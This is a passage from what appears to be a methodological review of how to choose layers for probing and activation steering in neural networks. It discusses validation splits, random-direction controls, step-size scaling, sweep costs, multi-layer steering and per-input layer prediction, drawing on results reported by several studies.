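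*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used such a procedure for probes on language models. It shortlisted the four best layers in the first 80% of the network, plus the best layer overall. The top three candidates differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, the study's measure. For nine of 12 models, scores were lower on a separate test than in validation, and the average absolute gap was 4.3%.

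When there are too few examples for three separate sets, nested cross-validation can replace them. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used it on 444 programming tasks to predict from a language model's activations whether its code would be correct. In each of 50 random splits, the study chose a layer using only 80% of the tasks and scored it on the other 20%. It chose layer 30 most often, but only in 16 splits, and layer 29 in 13. The average score therefore measures the whole procedure, in which the chosen layer varies, rather than the performance of layer 30.

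Reporting only the chosen layer hides how close other layers came to matching it. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for a compact internal state that a language model reuses for several later tasks. They chose the layer on validation data, fixed it before testing, and published the curve for all layers. The advantage of a shared state over separate ones began to rise around layers 10 to 12, stayed high from about layer 16 to layer 23, and peaked near layer 19. This plateau shows that the choice did not depend on an isolated spike. Ma and colleagues also recommend publishing a curve for each random seed, because an average can hide peaks at different layers.

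### Controls for an edit

An edit in any direction may change the output because it disturbs the network. The usual control is an edit of the same size in a random direction. When Wang and colleagues added a joy direction at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-Omni, the measured probability of joy rose by 0.152, while a random direction lowered it by 0.067. At four layers together, a random direction lowered it by 0.098. Zero change is therefore not always the right baseline, and several random directions are a better control than one because their effects vary.

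Ma and colleagues used a similar control when they copied part of one prompt's internal state into another prompt's run. Their combined score was 0.88 when the two prompts came from the same family of tasks and 0.53 for random insertions matched for size. The random insertions could score as high as 0.53 partly because two of the score's three components reward an edit for not disturbing or copying unrelated content, which an edit with no effect would also achieve.

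Step size needs its own control, because activations can be much longer at some layers than at others. If the typical length is 20 at layer 5 and 100 at layer 25, a step of length 10 is half of the activation at layer 5 but only a tenth at layer 25. Wang and colleagues made each step a fixed share of the activation's length:

h′ = h(x) + α ‖h(x)‖ v,

where v has length 1. Equal shares can still differ in how unusual they are along v, so it is safer to try several strengths at each layer.

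Comparisons should also use equal numbers of layers, because several edits can add up to one large edit, especially if their vectors point in similar directions. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.65 between the vectors of the effective layers in Llama-3-8B. Three vectors of length 1 with that similarity add up to a vector of length √(3 + 6 × 0.65) ≈ 2.6. If the layers in between leave the additions unchanged, steering three layers is roughly like steering one layer 2.6 times as hard, so a fair test would include that stronger single edit.

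The last control is to check for damage to other behaviour. Hundia and colleagues found that strong steering often produced nonsense, which a judge could mistake for hallucination, so they kept a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of its 32 responses were reasonably fluent.

Wang and colleagues tested their steered model on ordinary text and school mathematics. Its perplexity on the text (higher means worse prediction) rose from 5.62 to 8.39. They describe this rise as moderate, although it is almost 50%. Accuracy in mathematics went from 16% to 18%, but that accuracy was too low to begin with to fall much. For the watermark, the equivalent check is accuracy on clean images of every class.

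### An example of choosing layers by validation

In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a small language model's answers to exam questions in 14 subjects. They used 70% of the questions to find the most active neurons in each layer for each subject. Their edit strengthened the 100 most active neurons by 50% and the next 400 by 20%. On another 10% of the questions, they edited each of the 36 layers separately and kept the 21 where accuracy rose. They then edited the chosen layers together and tested the model on the remaining 20%.

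| Layers edited | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.56% |
| All 36 | 29.41% |
| The 21 chosen on validation data | 32.92% |

Editing all 36 layers did harm, while editing the 21 chosen layers helped. The number of chosen layers is weak evidence, since about 18 of 36 useless edits would also seem to help by chance. The test result is better evidence that validation found layers where editing helps. However, Pan and colleagues report no comparison with 21 random layers, so some of the 3.5-point difference may come from editing fewer layers.

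The gain over the unedited model also varied by subject. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points in chemistry and fell by 5.0 in philosophy. The same method raised accuracy by only 0.45 points on average in a larger model, Qwen3-8B.

### When is a full sweep cheap enough?

When the goal is to read from a layer, testing every layer is almost always practical, and it can change which one is chosen. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias on two small language models. In its harder tests, the last layer was never the best for detecting bias, and the best layer was the first or second in five of eight cases. Probing only late layers would have missed the best layer in those five cases.

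Edits to an image classifier are often affordable too. Take a network with 50 layers of similar cost, five strengths and 1,000 validation images. With stored activations, each edit requires running only the back part of the network, which is half the network on average. The sweep therefore costs the equivalent of

50 × 5 × 1,000 × ½ = 125,000 full passes.

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and training normally makes many passes through all of them. The sweep takes less than a tenth of the computing time of one pass, so there is little reason to rely on class separation to save time. This comparison no longer holds if every edit requires retraining or human judges.

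Testing takes more computation when the model writes long text. Hundia and colleagues' 110 combinations of layer and strength, with 32 validation prompts, require 3,520 responses for one behaviour in one model, and a judge must score each one for behaviour and fluency. A shortlist of three layers reduces this to 480. Testing sets of layers also takes many runs, since there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32. *TopoSteer* calls trying every set impractical. Nelwan and Wicaksono ran such a search, but on questions with one-word answers.

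When images are scarce, a short list of candidate layers is preferable to a full sweep, even if the sweep would take only minutes. Delzer and Bender's search with images of two blond men showed that fast computing does not make up for a shortage of images.

### Several layers at once

Editing several layers can help when one edit is too weak, but the best single layers do not always form the best set. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered Llama-3-8B towards answers that claim consciousness. They ranked layers by their average individual effect on the test questions, which favours this way of choosing layers. Steering the best layer raised the average probability of the target answer from 81.7% to 89.2%. Steering the best two gave 88.7%, and steering the best three gave 73.6%, which is lower than without steering.

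Steering more layers can also make the text much worse. For another trait in the same model, the number of severely degraded explanations rose from 30 with three steered layers to 261 with four and 624 with five. A researcher should therefore add layers one at a time and stop when validation results no longer improve.

One can choose several layers to edit all at once, or choose them one at a time and recompute the vectors and layer scores before each new choice, since each edit changes what later layers receive. *TopoSteer* compared the two methods with two and three layers in five models. Choosing one at a time did worse on the paper's main score in eight of ten comparisons, so the extra work is not clearly worthwhile.

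### A different layer for each input

A fixed layer may suit some inputs and harm others. In image classifiers, Wang and Lu's method of predicting a layer for each image beat the best fixed layer. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found a similar advantage in language models. They used 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, one set per behaviour, and split each set into 40% for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. They tried every layer on each training question, recorded the best one, and trained a small network to predict it from the question's text.

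Their measure, steerability, is how fast the model's preference for the matching answer rises with the strength of the edit. With mean-difference vectors, the predicted layers improved average steerability over the best fixed layer from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen-1.5-14B. These gains of 19% and 12% are well below the 55% and 86% that Gadgil and colleagues found when they used each question's actual best layer. Collecting the data takes no more compute than a sweep for a fixed layer, because both try every layer on every training question. In use, the prediction adds less than a second per input.

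With mean-difference vectors, steering at the top two predicted layers worked even better on these questions than steering at one. One layer was still better than two when a network generated a separate vector for each input.

Nelwan and Wicaksono extended the idea to sets of layers. They report that each input's own best layers beat those of other inputs, but this is weak evidence, because an input's best layers are by definition the ones that work best on it. Their predictor's results are more informative, since it was not given the test answers. With three layers, it achieved 93% of the best possible gain in Llama-3-8B and 65% in Aya-Expanse-8B, on questions where the model was not already almost certain of the matching answer.

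The yes-or-no format may explain some of this success. The matching answer was "yes" for some questions and "no" for others, and steering a fixed set of layers in Llama often helped the "yes" questions while harming the "no" questions. A separate classifier predicted the matching answer from the question's text with an AUC of at least 0.949. The layer predictor used the same text features, so it could have learned to pick layers that push towards "yes" or "no" as required, without learning where the model represents the trait.

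Choosing a layer for each input also requires enough labelled examples to train a predictor. Gadgil and colleagues used 400 per behaviour. If a watermark always looks the same and appears in the same corner, the best layer may vary little between images, so it makes sense to try a fixed layer first. A predictor is more worth trying when the cue varies in size and position and validation shows that the fixed edit harms a recognisable group of images.
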